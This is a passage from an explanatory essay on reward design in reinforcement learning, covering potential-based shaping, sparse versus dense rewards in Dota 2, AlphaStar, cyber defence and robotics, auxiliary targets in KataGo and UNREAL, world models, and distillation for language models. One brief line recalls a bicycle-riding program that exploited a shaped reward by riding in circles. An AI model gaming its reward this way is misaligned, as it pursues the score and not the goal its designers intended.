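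In the corridor, the designer can use the position minus 4 as the potential, which is −4 at the start and 0 at the goal. Without a discount, each step forward earns 1 point and each step back loses 1, so pacing back and forth earns nothing. Every route to the goal earns 14 points, even a very slow one, because the original reward of 10 for arriving didn't favour speed and potential-based shaping preserves the designer's original goal, including its flaws.

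The factor γ in the formula matters when future rewards are discounted. Without it, a move would earn Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and the penalty for a step back would count slightly less than the reward for the step forward before it, so pacing would again earn a little each time.

The method also repairs the chess reward that favoured a greedy program over a careful one. If the potential is 0.1 for each piece the program has captured, and zero once the game is over, a capture still earns 0.1 immediately, but the final move subtracts all these points. The greedy program then averages 0.2 per game and the careful one 1.0, the same as if only results were rewarded. If the designer forgot to set the potential to zero at the end, the greedy program would keep its points for captures and again score higher than the careful one.

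Ng and colleagues also showed that other kinds of extra reward can change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task. Some leave it unchanged, such as the points for correct digits on the 20-digit lock, even though the learner keeps those points.

### A first guess at the value function

The theorem doesn't cover how quickly a learner finds the best policy. A potential that is higher in dead ends would leave the best policy unchanged but lead the learner away from the goal.

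In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on the theorem, Klassen (2016) points out that the ideal potential is the value function of the best policy. An action's average shaped reward then equals its advantage under that policy, which is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for every worse one. The learner can find the best action by looking only one step ahead, even if the original reward arrives thousands of steps later, but anyone who knows this value function has already solved the task.

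A rough estimate can still help. Ng and colleagues tested one on a grid where the learner had to reach the opposite corner and lost 1 point per step. Each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated how many points the learner would still lose by dividing its distance to the goal by 0.8, so a state 10 steps away had a potential of −12.5. This potential sped up learning, and so did one half as large.

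Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for many algorithms, potential-based shaping does the same thing as changing the learner's starting values. Imagine two learners that store an estimated return Q(s, a) for every state and action. The first starts with estimates of zero and receives the shaping reward. The second receives no shaping reward, but its estimates start at Φ(s). After a move that earns reward r, the first learner corrects its estimate in proportion to

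$$r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

The second learner makes the same correction, because its estimates already include Φ(s) and Φ(s′). Suppose both learners first step from position 2 to position 3 in the corridor. The first learner has estimates of zero and receives a shaping reward of 1, so its error is 1. The second receives no reward, but it moves from a state it values at −2 to one it values at −1, so its error is also 1. The two learners' estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. They therefore behave identically if they choose actions by comparing estimates within a state, as most such learners do.

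Potential-based shaping has the same effect as putting knowledge about how to win into the initial value function, so the learner can correct a bad guess in either case. This removes much of the apparent conflict between shaping and the textbook's advice to put such knowledge in the initial value function instead of the reward.

Wiewiora's result also explains how a harmless-looking potential can slow learning. In tasks where a learner has to find a goal, starting values that are too low can make the search take exponentially long, because the actions it tries first look better than those it hasn't tried. In a deterministic environment, starting values that are too high make the learner try everything, which takes far less time in the worst case. Wiewiora's proof covers learners that keep a table of estimates. Starting values are harder to set directly in a neural network, so adding a shaping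 reward may be more practical.

*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta et al., 2022) analyses how much such a guess can reduce the data a learner needs. It assumes that the designer's estimate of each state's value is correct to within a known factor. Its algorithm uses these estimates to limit the learner's optimism about unexplored states, so the learner can ignore parts of the environment that can't lead to a good result. The data it needs then depends mainly on the size of what is left. The reduction is large when a rough guess rules out most states, but there is nothing to base such a guess on in the sparse lock.

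Many robot designers reward good states directly instead of rewarding improvement. The *Humanoid* task, for example, gives 5 points at every step for staying upright, whereas a potential-based version would reward the robot only for becoming more upright. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares the two approaches on a walking humanoid robot. Potential-based terms made learning only slightly faster, but their weights needed less careful tuning. The theorem gives reason to expect the easier tuning, because a badly chosen weight can slow learning but doesn't change the goal.

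### Learning the intermediate reward from past successes

Someone has to know enough about a task to write a potential for it. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, instead compute an intermediate reward from the learner's own successes and failures. For an action a in state s at step h of an attempt, their reward is

$$r_h(s,a) = r^{\text{out}}(s) + \lambda\,\text{clip}_\beta\!\left(\log\frac{w_h^+(s,a)}{w_h^-(s,a)}\right)$$

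Here r^out is the usual reward of 1 for success, w⁺ is the share of successful attempts that included this action in this state at this step, and w⁻ is the same share for failed attempts. The number λ sets the weight of the extra term, and clipping keeps that term between −β and β.

Suppose a robot arm has opened a drawer 10 times and failed 40 times. It gripped the handle in 8 of the successes and 4 of the failures. The shares are 0.8 and 0.1, and the logarithm of their ratio is about 2.1, so gripping the handle earns a bonus. If it touched a nearby cupboard in 1 success and 20 failures, the logarithm is about −1.6, so touching the cupboard loses points. Camera images rarely repeat exactly, so in practice Tsao and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish actions in successful attempts from those in failed ones, and calculate the ratio from its output.

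This extra reward isn't the difference of a potential, so the theorem of Ng and colleagues doesn't cover it. Tsao and colleagues prove separately that it preserves the best policies if the environment is deterministic, because any action that once led to success can then do so again. In a random environment, the action might have worked only by luck. They call the assumption of a deterministic environment the main limitation of their theory.

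Their experiments suggest that the method also works without perfect determinism. They used it to improve robot policies that had first learned from human demonstrations. On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, the final success rate was consistently above 80%. With one of the two training algorithms, the method either needed at most half as much experience as the alternatives or reached a much higher success rate. On a physical arm, it reached over 80% on all three tasks: placing a toy corn cob in a pot, opening a drawer and covering a knife with a cloth. When only success was rewarded, the arm did not get better at the first two tasks.

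The penalties for resembling failures mattered. When Tsao and colleagues replaced some of the failed attempts in the classifier's training data with successful ones, the robot learned more slowly.

The method needs successes to copy. The robots in these experiments either started with a policy that sometimes worked or had successful demonstrations to learn from. A learner that has never opened the lock can't use its failures to work out which digits were right. But a learner that succeeds occasionally can learn much more from each success with this method than with a single reward at the end.

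### Dota 2: the same game with and without intermediate rewards

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy the main building in each other's base. Each player controls one "hero". A game lasts about 45 minutes, and OpenAI's program chose roughly 20,000 actions per hero in that time. This makes credit assignment much harder than in chess, where a game lasts about 80 moves.

OpenAI (2018) first trained a program for a one-against-one version of the game. Its reward included points for killing enemies and for landing the final blow on computer-controlled units. A second program, rewarded only for winning or losing, trained about ten times more slowly, and its progress stalled for a while in the middle. It reached a TrueSkill rating of 70, about the level of a semi-professional, compared with 90 for the best program with the shaped reward.

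OpenAI listed this among its surprising findings because the win-only program did so well. The 20-point gap may overstate the effect of intermediate rewards, since 90 was the rating of OpenAI's best one-against-one program, which may not have come from a matched training run.

For the five-player game, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a reward with 21 terms, including these:

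| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an outermost tower | 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | The hero |
| Gaining 100 experience points | 0.2 | The hero |
| Dying | −1 | The hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero |
| Each second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 | The hero |

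Berner and colleagues subtracted 0.6 from the reward for killing an enemy to keep the total from being too large, because a kill also earns reward through the large amount of gold and experience it brings.

OpenAI Five's developers also subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's, so the two teams couldn't both score highly by leaving each other alone. They reduced every reward except the one for winning as the game went on, because heroes grow stronger and late events would otherwise dominate training. Thirty minutes into a game, destroying a barracks was worth about 1.3 points instead of 6.

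The third adjustment was "team spirit", a number τ between 0 and 1 that sets how much of their rewards the heroes share. If hero i earns ρᵢ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho$$

Suppose one hero earns 10 points and the other four earn none. With τ = 0, the first hero receives all 10. With τ = 0.5, it receives 6 and each of the others receives 1. With τ = 1, each hero receives 2. OpenAI raised τ from 0 to 1 during training. At low values, a hero's reward depends mostly on its own actions, so it learns basic skills from a less noisy signal. At 1, the reward no longer favors a hero's own gold over the team's success.

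Berner and colleagues modelled their reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but the guarantee doesn't apply to it. The health term comes close to that form, because a hero loses points when injured and regains them when healed, but a hero keeps the points for gold even after spending or losing it. A team could therefore, in theory, have preferred collecting gold to winning. The program still beat the world champions by two games to none in April 2019, then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public.

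In a small-scale test, the five-player program was rewarded only for winning and reached a TrueSkill rating of 155. On this scale, random play scores 0, a hand-written program about 105, and the version that beat the world champions 254. The win-only program played worse early in a game but learned to coordinate fights towards the end. It needed far more data than the version trained with intermediate rewards, and OpenAI never tried it at full scale, so nobody knows whether it would have reached the same level.

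Hand-written rewards can also contain mistakes that go unnoticed. In one version of the program that beat amateur teams, a bug imposed a large penalty for reaching level 25. Some rewards also turned out to be unnecessary. OpenAI first used a reward to teach the one-against-one program to slow down its own team's units by standing in their way, a common human tactic. When an employee left a two-against-two program training during a holiday, it learned the tactic without that reward.

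### AlphaStar: a reward for winning, plus human games

AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, seems to support rewarding the outcome rather than intermediate steps. *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes its main reward as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discount. AlphaStar reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players.

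But AlphaStar didn't learn from this reward alone. It first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. The reinforcement learning that followed penalized its policy for moving too far from the imitation policy. In some training games, it also received rewards for building roughly the same things in the same order as in a sampled human game.

OpenAI's program started from random play and learned what to do from frequent rewards. AlphaStar could rely on a sparser reward because it had already learned to play complete games sensibly by imitating humans. It also received an intermediate reward, but for following human build orders rather than for gold or kills. AlphaStar is therefore good evidence that a reward for winning can turn a competent player into an excellent one, but it provides little evidence that the same reward could train a competent player from scratch in a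 game of this size.

### Cyber defence: a sparse reward that comes often

In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) found tasks on which sparse rewards did better than dense ones. Their programs defended simulated computer networks by scanning for intruders, restoring infected machines and placing decoys. Designers in this field usually combine many penalties, such as one for each infected machine and one for each action with drawbacks.

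The researchers compared such rewards with much simpler ones. They trained 25 programs with each reward in each setting and judged them all by the average number of infected machines, including machines infected and restored within a single step, which the usual scoring misses. The two simulators were Yawning Titan, with networks of 2 to 50 machines in a line, and MiniCAGE, with 13 machines in three subnetworks.

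| Reward at each step | Infected machines, Yawning Titan | Infected machines, MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|
| +1 if the network is clean | 2.69 | 1.29 |
| +1 if clean, −1 for the worst outcome | 2.00 | 1.35 |
| −1 for the worst outcome only | 10.29 | 2.77 |
| −1 per infected machine | 6.29 | – |
| Standard mixture of penalties | 6.21 | 1.41 |

In Yawning Titan, the worst outcome was that every machine was infected. In MiniCAGE, it was an attack on the main operational server, and the network still counted as "clean" if the attacker was only in the least important subnetwork.

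In the largest Yawning Titan network, with the attacker moving first, all 25 programs trained with either of the first two rewards found the best possible strategy, and none of those trained with dense rewards did. This is surprising for the dense reward of −1 per infected machine, because it measures almost exactly what the researchers wanted to minimise. That reward probably failed because it was hard to learn from, not because it described the wrong goal. Limiting an infection to a few machines already raises the reward a lot, and the programs may have stopped improving once they had learned to do that.

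The sparse reward for a clean network worked because the programs received it often. Each attempt began with a clean network, so even an untrained program earned some reward at the start and could learn to keep earning it. But the penalty for total infection became rarer as a program improved, so it gave the program less and less to learn from.

Bates and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards made training more reliable and policies less risky. Their Yawning Titan results strongly support this, but those from the more realistic MiniCAGE are mixed. In MiniCAGE, scores fluctuated less during training with sparse rewards, but final results varied more between training runs. In the worst 5% of attempts, programs rewarded for a clean network had about 3.1 infected machines, compared with 2.0 for the standard dense reward. Intruders gained control of far fewer important machines overall with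 the clean-network reward. However, they attacked the operational server more often, 0.28 times per attempt compared with 0.03, so a company that cared mainly about that server would have preferred the dense reward.

### Sparse first, dense later

A designer can also change the reward during training. *From Sparse to Dense* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares four schedules: sparse reward throughout, dense reward throughout, sparse then dense, and dense then sparse. The dense reward adds a potential based on the distance to the goal, so in theory all four schedules have the same best policy and differ only in how well the learner finds it.

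The idea comes from toddlers, who explore freely before pursuing particular goals, and from the psychologist Edward Tolman's experiments with rats. Once food was placed in a maze, rats that had explored it without food found their way faster than rats that had received food from the start.

The sparse-then-dense schedule gave the best result on every task. These are the scores on three of them, using the best of three switching times for each mixed schedule:

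| Task | Sparse | Dense | Sparse then dense | Dense then sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a robot arm to a target | 0 | 64.2 | 94.2 | 0 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 142.5 | 139.7 | 168.9 | 142.4 |
| Finding a goal in a 3D playroom | 17.5 | 18.9 | 25.8 | 17.6 |

The robot arm learned nothing from the sparse reward alone, but training on that reward first still helped, presumably because the arm gathered varied experience before the dense reward began to narrow what it tried.

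However, the arm scored 94.2 only when the switch came a quarter of the way through training. When it came after a twelfth or a sixth, the arm scored about 65.5, hardly better than with the dense reward throughout. On the landing task, switching after a sixth of training brought the average down to 63.4, with very large differences between runs. Picking the best of three switch times also favors the mixed schedules, since the fixed ones had only one version each. The results show that a period of free exploration can help, but a designer would have to search for the right length on each new task.

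### Why different rewards won

The most important difference between these cases is how often an untrained learner earns the reward. The cyber-defence programs earned it from the first step, and rewarding only the goal worked best or nearly best for them. The robot arm in Park and colleagues' experiment never reached its target with the sparse reward, so it needed a denser one at some point.

Dota 2 lies between these extremes. Self-play makes wins common, but a program rewarded only for winning gets one result for around 20,000 actions per hero. Such programs did learn, but much more slowly than those given intermediate rewards. The intermediate rewards mainly saved data, as they did in Generals.io, where the lead of the shaped agents shrank with more training. That saving matters more when data is harder to collect. A fast simulator can easily produce millions of extra games, while a physical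 robot arm might need months for the same number of attempts.

The quality of the intermediate reward matters too. The bicycle program received frequent feedback but learned to ride in circles. A potential would have prevented the circling, but a misleading one would not have helped the program learn. The penalty per infected machine shows that even frequent feedback about the right quantity can lead to worse policies than a reward for success alone.

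None of these comparisons shows how well each approach could perform if both were tuned with equal effort. OpenAI's team used its knowledge of the game to design its reward terms, and developed its other training settings with those terms in place. For the win-only test in the five-player game, the team extended the discount's time horizon from 3 minutes to an hour but kept the other settings. Bates and colleagues used a standard software library's default settings for all their rewards and tested only a few of the many possible dense ones. A carefully tuned sparse reward could do better in Dota 2 than OpenAI's did, and a better dense reward might match the sparse one in cyber defence.

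## Can a learner have one reward and many other training signals?

A chess program rewarded only for winning can also learn to predict which pieces will be left at the end of the game. These predictions earn no reward, but when one is wrong, training adjusts the program's parameters to make it more accurate. The program therefore learns many things from each game, even though its only reward comes at the end.

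In practice, the designer adds the prediction errors to the quantity that training reduces:

$$L = L_{\text{reward}} + \lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2 + \dots$$

L_reward is the part that comes from the reward. Each other term is the error on one *auxiliary target*, something the learner predicts in addition to pursuing reward, and each λ is a weight. The same neural network usually makes the predictions and chooses the moves, so what it learns for one purpose can help with the other.

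Auxiliary targets avoid the problem with rewarding captures. A reward of 0.1 per captured piece gives a program a reason to capture more. If the program is instead trained to predict how many pieces it will capture, correctly predicting three scores no better than correctly predicting none. A badly chosen target can still take up the network's capacity, but it doesn't change which way of playing earns the most reward.

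### KataGo: who will own each point of the board?

KataGo is a Go program that learns through AlphaZero's loop of search and self-play, starting from random moves. Its developer's paper, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), points out that AlphaZero's value function learns from only one noisy, binary result per game. In Go, that result depends on which player owns each point of the board at the end. The player with more points wins, after the second player receives a fixed compensation. KataGo therefore also predicts the owner of every point and the final score.

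The ownership error is

$$L_{\text{own}} = -w\sum_{l}\sum_{p} o(l,p)\,\log \hat o(l,p)$$

Here o(l, p) is 1 if player p ends up owning point l, 0 if the other player does and 0.5 if they share it. The network's prediction is ô, and w is a weight.

Suppose KataGo loses a game because it misjudged one corner. It predicted a 90% chance of owning each of 20 points there, and the opponent took them all. For each of the other 341 points, it gave the eventual owner a probability of 95%. Each corner point then adds 2.3 to the total error and each other point only 0.05, so the corner accounts for more than 70% of the error. The result alone would show that the network's evaluation of the position was too optimistic, but not where. Training would need many more games to trace the error to such corners.

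Wu suggests, as a general rule, that a learner will probably benefit from also predicting smaller events when its main target is made up of them or closely related to them.

To measure the effect, Wu trained versions of KataGo for about two days with one technique missing from each. The full version reached an Elo rating of 1,329. The version without the ownership and score targets reached 1,139, and took 1.65 times as long as the full version to reach that rating. Removing another auxiliary target, the opponent's next move, had a smaller effect. That version reached 1,255 and took 1.3 times as long as the full version to do so. The ownership and score targets were still helping at the end of these runs, when the program was about as strong as a human professional.

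In its main run, KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, after 19 days on about 27 graphics processors. It used 1.4 processor-years of computation, about a fiftieth of ELF's 74. The auxiliary targets explain only a small part of that difference. Wu tested several techniques separately, including these targets and changes to the search and the network design. If their effects multiply, the auxiliary targets reduced the computation needed by a factor of about two, and all the tested techniques together reduced it by a factor of about nine.

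KataGo also departs a little from rewarding only a win. Its search maximises

$$u(x) = \pm 1 + c\cdot\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x-x_0}{b}\right)$$

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second term, x is the final score difference, x₀ is the difference the network predicts when the search begins, and b is the width of the board. The weight c was 0.5 for the first two days of the main run and 0.4 after that.

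With c = 0.4, every win is worth between 0.6 and 1.4 and every loss between −1.4 and −0.6, so KataGo never chooses a certain loss over a certain win. But it will accept a slightly lower chance of winning for a larger margin. On a full-size board, one extra point near the expected score is worth about as much as an extra two thirds of a percentage point in the chance of winning. The reward still arrives only at the end of the game, so it is as sparse as AlphaZero's, but it also depends on the final margin.

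Wu added this term to make the program better at analysing human games and at playing with a handicap. When a program starts far behind, it gives nearly every move the same tiny chance of winning, so it needs the score to tell good moves from bad ones. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* notes that ELF and other programs trained like AlphaZero play handicap games badly. The term also seems to speed up learning, according to Jane Street's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, a blog post about an earlier run, contrary to the intuition of people who had worked on older Go programs. The search needs the score prediction to calculate the term, so removing KataGo's ownership and score targets also removed its preference for larger wins, which may explain part of the resulting 190-point Elo loss.

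### An exact reward that still left mistakes

Better signals can also help when the reward is exactly right and the game is small. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a grid, which removes that square and everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) trained an AlphaZero-style program on Chomp and on Connect Four, then used perfect solvers to check every move. It also trained a version with an auxiliary target of giving high probability to the solver's best moves. Both versions used the same self-play, search and reward.

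| Game | Flawless games, results only | Flawless games, with solver's moves | Correct moves, results only | Correct moves, with solver's moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | 0 of 60 | 34 of 60 | 60.9% | 94.8% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | 0 of 60 | 60 of 60 | 47.4% | 100% |
| Connect Four | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 84.9% |

Even the program's perfect record on the larger Chomp board covers only positions from its own games. In positions that Kong and colleagues reached by random moves, the program chose correctly 83% of the time.

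The reward for winning described the goal perfectly in all three games, so the original program's mistakes came from the limits of what it had learned. The solver's moves aren't a practical remedy, because a designer who has a perfect solver doesn't need the program. KataGo's ownership target is more useful because it can be computed from the rules and the finished game, without knowing the best move.

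### UNREAL: learning to change the screen

Outside board games, a learner often has to make sense of raw images before it can do anything useful. In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) trained a program called UNREAL on Labyrinth, a set of 3D games that includes mazes with apples worth 1 point and a goal worth 10. They also gave it three extra tasks.

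In "pixel control", UNREAL divides the screen into a 20-by-20 grid and learns, for each cell, which actions would change the pixels there the most. Each cell has its own artificial reward and its own policy. UNREAL never follows these 400 policies and learns them only to train the network they share with the policy that plays the game. By learning to change the picture, the network learns how walking and turning work, even before UNREAL has found an apple.

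The second task is to look at three frames and predict whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. Half of the examples come from moments just before a reward, even if rewards are rare in the game. This imbalance would distort a value function, but it does no harm here because the prediction doesn't influence which action UNREAL takes. The third task is to train the value function again on recent experience.

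Over 13 levels, UNREAL averaged 87% of an expert human's score, compared with 54% for the same program without the extra tasks. UNREAL matched the simpler program's best result with about a tenth as much experience, and on one level the simpler program learned nothing.

The choice of extra task affected how well the agent learned. On three maze levels, Jaderberg and colleagues compared pixel control with predicting how the pixels would change and with reconstructing the current image. Pixel control worked best, then predicting changes. Reconstruction sped up learning at first but led to lower final scores than training with no extra task. The researchers suspect that training put too much weight on reconstructing irrelevant parts of the image, since objects that give rewards are rarely in view.

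### Subproblems that an agent sets itself

UNREAL's designers chose its extra tasks, but Richard Sutton has proposed that an agent set its own subproblems while still having only one reward. The agent picks a feature of its situation that seems to matter and learns to bring it about. While working on the subproblem, it counts its ordinary reward plus a bonus that depends on the feature's value when the agent stops.

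Suppose a delivery robot earns points for delivering parcels and loses 1 point per minute. It finds that being at a charging station matters, so it sets itself the subproblem of reaching one, with a bonus of 10 for stopping there. The subproblem keeps the penalty for time, so a four-minute route scores 6, a seven-minute route scores 3, and the robot learns the quicker one. But the bonus is used only for learning this skill. The robot decides whether to recharge at all based only on the points for parcels and minutes.

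Sutton had worked on parts of this idea for decades. According to Jaderberg and colleagues, the 2011 Horde system learned value functions for many artificial rewards at once, but each had its own parameters, so they didn't improve a shared network as UNREAL's did. UNREAL makes no direct use of the skills it learns, whereas Sutton wants the agent to plan with them. The hard part is choosing good subproblems, because an agent could spend its whole life learning to bring about things that never matter.

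### World models

A *world model* is a learned model that predicts what will happen after each action. It can provide a training signal at every step, because the learner can soon compare each prediction with what happened.

MuZero's predicted lists of numbers were a kind of world model, but the program learned them only from rewards, values and the moves its search preferred. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, found that these signals were too weak when the program had little experience. After each action, their version, EfficientZero, also turns the real next screen into a list of numbers, and training moves the predicted list closer to it. The lists contain at least a few hundred numbers, so each step provides far more information than a single reward.

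Ye and colleagues tested EfficientZero on 26 Atari games with about two hours of play per game. They put each score on a scale where random play is 0% and a human is 100%:

| Program | Play per game | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 2 hours | 56% | 23% |
| EfficientZero without the check | 2 hours | 88% | 34% |
| EfficientZero | 2 hours | 194% | 109% |
| DQN | about 925 hours | 220% | 96% |

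The averages combine very different results from individual games. In *Breakout*, EfficientZero scored about 14 times as high as the human on this scale, which raises the mean. In *Private Eye*, it scored 97 points and the human scored 69,571. A good world model helps a program make better use of the rewards it finds, but doesn't necessarily help it find them. On the 20-digit lock, a learner could predict perfectly how each action changes the digits without knowing anything about the code.

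DreamerV3 goes further and learns its behaviour from its model's predictions. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) describe a model that compresses each observation, then predicts the next compressed observation, the reward and whether the attempt will continue. It also learns to reconstruct the original observation. The policy and the value function then train on 16-step sequences that the model generates, and the value function estimates the rewards beyond those steps. Using the same settings throughout, DreamerV3 outperformed specialised programs across more than 150 tasks.

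To find out which signals mattered, the researchers stopped either the reconstruction error or the reward and value errors from shaping the model's internal representation. DreamerV3 depended mostly on reconstruction. It uses its representation to predict the future, so a detail that seems irrelevant now may matter a few steps later. UNREAL only has to choose an action from its representation, which may be why its result looks like the opposite.

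DreamerV3 was also the first program to collect diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* from scratch, without human data. An attempt lasts up to 36,000 steps, and experienced players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond. Every trained copy found diamonds within 100 million steps. The world model isn't the only reason for this success, because the task has a sequence of 12 items and the learner gets rewards for earlier ones, such as an iron pickaxe, before it reaches the diamond.

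Its successor, Dreamer 4, found diamonds without playing the game during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first trained a world model on recorded videos, only some of which needed to include the player's actions. They then trained a policy to imitate the recorded players and a reward model to predict the recorded rewards. Finally, they improved the policy by reinforcement learning inside the world model, with a penalty for moving too far from the imitation policy. Getting a diamond took more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

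World models are also becoming more general. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports a single model that learned all 26 Atari games and averaged 110% of the human score. A comparable method with a separate model for each game reached 114% but used twice as much storage.

### Pretraining: the largest case

Dreamer 4's three stages closely resemble the training of a language model. A language model first learns to predict text, often then learns to imitate good answers, and later improves on that imitation through reinforcement learning.

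Pretraining is by far the largest case of dense training before a sparse reward. If s is the text so far and y the token that comes next, the error at that position is

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid s)$$

A model that gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 has an error of 0.69, and one that gives it 0.01 has an error of 4.6. Training on 10 trillion tokens produces 10 trillion of these error signals. If developers then train the model on 10 million attempts at mathematics problems, it gets 10 million scores, one for each whole solution.

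The sparse reward depends on this preparation because it can reinforce only solutions that the model already finds occasionally. Results for "reinforcement learning with only a correct-answer reward" are therefore little evidence of what a model trained from scratch could learn from such a reward.

Pretraining is incomplete preparation, though, because the model learns to continue text that other people wrote and gets no feedback on how it handles its own mistakes. A model that makes a sign error on line 3 of a calculation has to continue from that error, and may have seen few examples of how to notice and fix one.

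### On-policy distillation: a teacher scores every token

In on-policy distillation, a small model, the student, writes a response. A stronger model, the teacher, then calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point in the response. Training makes the student's probabilities more like the teacher's.

The usual measure of the difference is a *divergence* called the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the text so far, s, and every possible next token v, it is

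$$D(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T) = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid s)}{\pi_T(v\mid s)}$$

Here π_θ is the student and π_T the teacher. The divergence is zero if they match exactly and positive otherwise. Training reduces the average divergence over texts the student generates.

Suppose the next token in a solution has to be "plus" or "minus". The student gives "plus" a probability of 0.8, and the teacher gives it 0.2. The divergence is

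$$0.8\log\frac{0.8}{0.2} + 0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.8} \approx 0.83$$

If the student writes "plus", that token gets a score of log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39. If it writes "minus", the token gets +1.39. So the student learns which sign to favor at this point without a check of the final answer.

*Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Sang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that each small update of this kind is the same as a policy gradient update in which each token's score is its reward. The boundary between a reward and another training signal is therefore less clear here than it was for KataGo. However, this reward changes as the student learns and drops to zero once the student matches the teacher. It also measures agreement with the teacher rather than correctness.

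Older forms of distillation train the student on text that the teacher wrote. This is easier at the start, because the teacher may assign such low probabilities to a weak student's own attempts that the scores become extreme and training unstable. But, as in pretraining, the student never practises recovering from its own mistakes.

### Learning from an error message

A model can also act as its own teacher if it has extra information. In self-distillation from feedback, the model attempts a task without help. It then processes the attempt again with feedback in its prompt, such as an error message, and calculates new probabilities for each token. Training moves the model's original probabilities towards the new ones, so that it learns to manage without the feedback.

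For example, a model writes a program that fails with a "list index out of range" error. When it wrote the program, the model assigned the faulty index a probability of 0.7. Given the error message, it assigns the same token only 0.1. That token gets a strongly negative score, while most other tokens score close to zero. A plain reward for passing the tests would have penalized every token equally.

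Sana and colleagues cite a method of this kind, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, which can use error messages, a judge's comments or explanations. These methods turn feedback that the model would otherwise only read into a training signal. Teacher and student are also the same model, so they start out close together and the scores are less likely to become extreme. But the model has to understand the feedback. If it can't tell from an error message which line is wrong, its new probabilities will be much like the old ones and it will learn very little.

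### Sparse reward for the teacher, dense training for the student

Sang and colleagues asked which model developers should train on a limited supply of problems with checkable answers. Developers can use the problems to train the small model they want to release, or they can train a larger teacher on them with a sparse reward, then pass on what it has learned to the small model through dense training.

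They tested both plans on a student with 1.7 billion parameters and a teacher with 8 billion. The reward was for correct answers only. After the teacher's reinforcement learning, the student first imitated solutions that the teacher had written, as a warm-up, and then learned by on-policy distillation. These are the student's average scores over 16 attempts per problem, on a standard set of competition problems called MATH and on two years of the AIME competition:

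| How the student learned | MATH | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the student itself | 75.9% | 19.8% | 17.1% |
| From a teacher without the reinforcement learning | 71.5% | 15.0% | 10.6% |
| From the trained teacher, both steps | 79.3% | 25.2% | 20.2% |
| From the trained teacher, without the warm-up | 77.6% | 23.0% | 18.9% |
| From the trained teacher, warm-up only | 76.0% | 22.4% | 19.4% |

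The second row is the most informative. Dense training from a larger model worked less well than a sparse reward on the small one when the teacher had not learned from the reward, so a dense signal is not necessarily a good one. The methods ranked in the same order with Llama models, where even a 70-billion-parameter teacher did not help an 8-billion-parameter student until the teacher had gone through reinforcement learning. The order also held in programming, although the teacher without reinforcement learning was less than one point behind.

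A bigger teacher wasn't better either. The student scored 78.6% on MATH with a trained 14-billion-parameter teacher. Sang and colleagues recommend using the smallest teacher that clearly outperforms the student.

The gap between the two plans is convincing for cases where problems are scarce. Both plans used the same pool of problems, but reinforcement learning takes much more computation per attempt on an 8-billion-parameter model than on a student a fifth of its size, so a developer with plenty of problems and few processors might choose differently. The value of using both steps is also clearer on MATH than on AIME. The last three rows differ by 1.6 to 3.3 points on MATH, where the uncertainty is 0.7 to 0.9 points, but by only 0.5 to 2.8 points on AIME, where the uncertainty is 1.3 to 1.6 points.

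Sang and colleagues also tested whether the student can still benefit from a sparse reward after the dense training. They trained the teacher and the student as before on half of the problems, which brought the student to 75.4% on MATH. Reinforcement learning on the other half then raised this to 78.5%. The same number of extra updates on the old problems raised it only to 75.7%, so the improvement came from the new problems and not just from more training.

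### What a teacher can't supply

The divergence is smallest when the student behaves exactly like the teacher, so distillation does not reward the student for surpassing the teacher. Suppose a student discovers a shorter proof that the teacher would never have tried. The student gives the first unusual step a probability of 0.3, while the teacher gives it 0.001. That step gets a score of about −5.7, so training makes it less likely, even though the proof is correct and a checker that looks only at the result would give it full marks.

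Silver and Sutton warn about this ceiling with human judges, but here the judge is another model. In practice, the student may stop well below the ceiling. After its own reinforcement learning, the 8-billion-parameter teacher scored 88.4% on MATH, nine points more than its best student.

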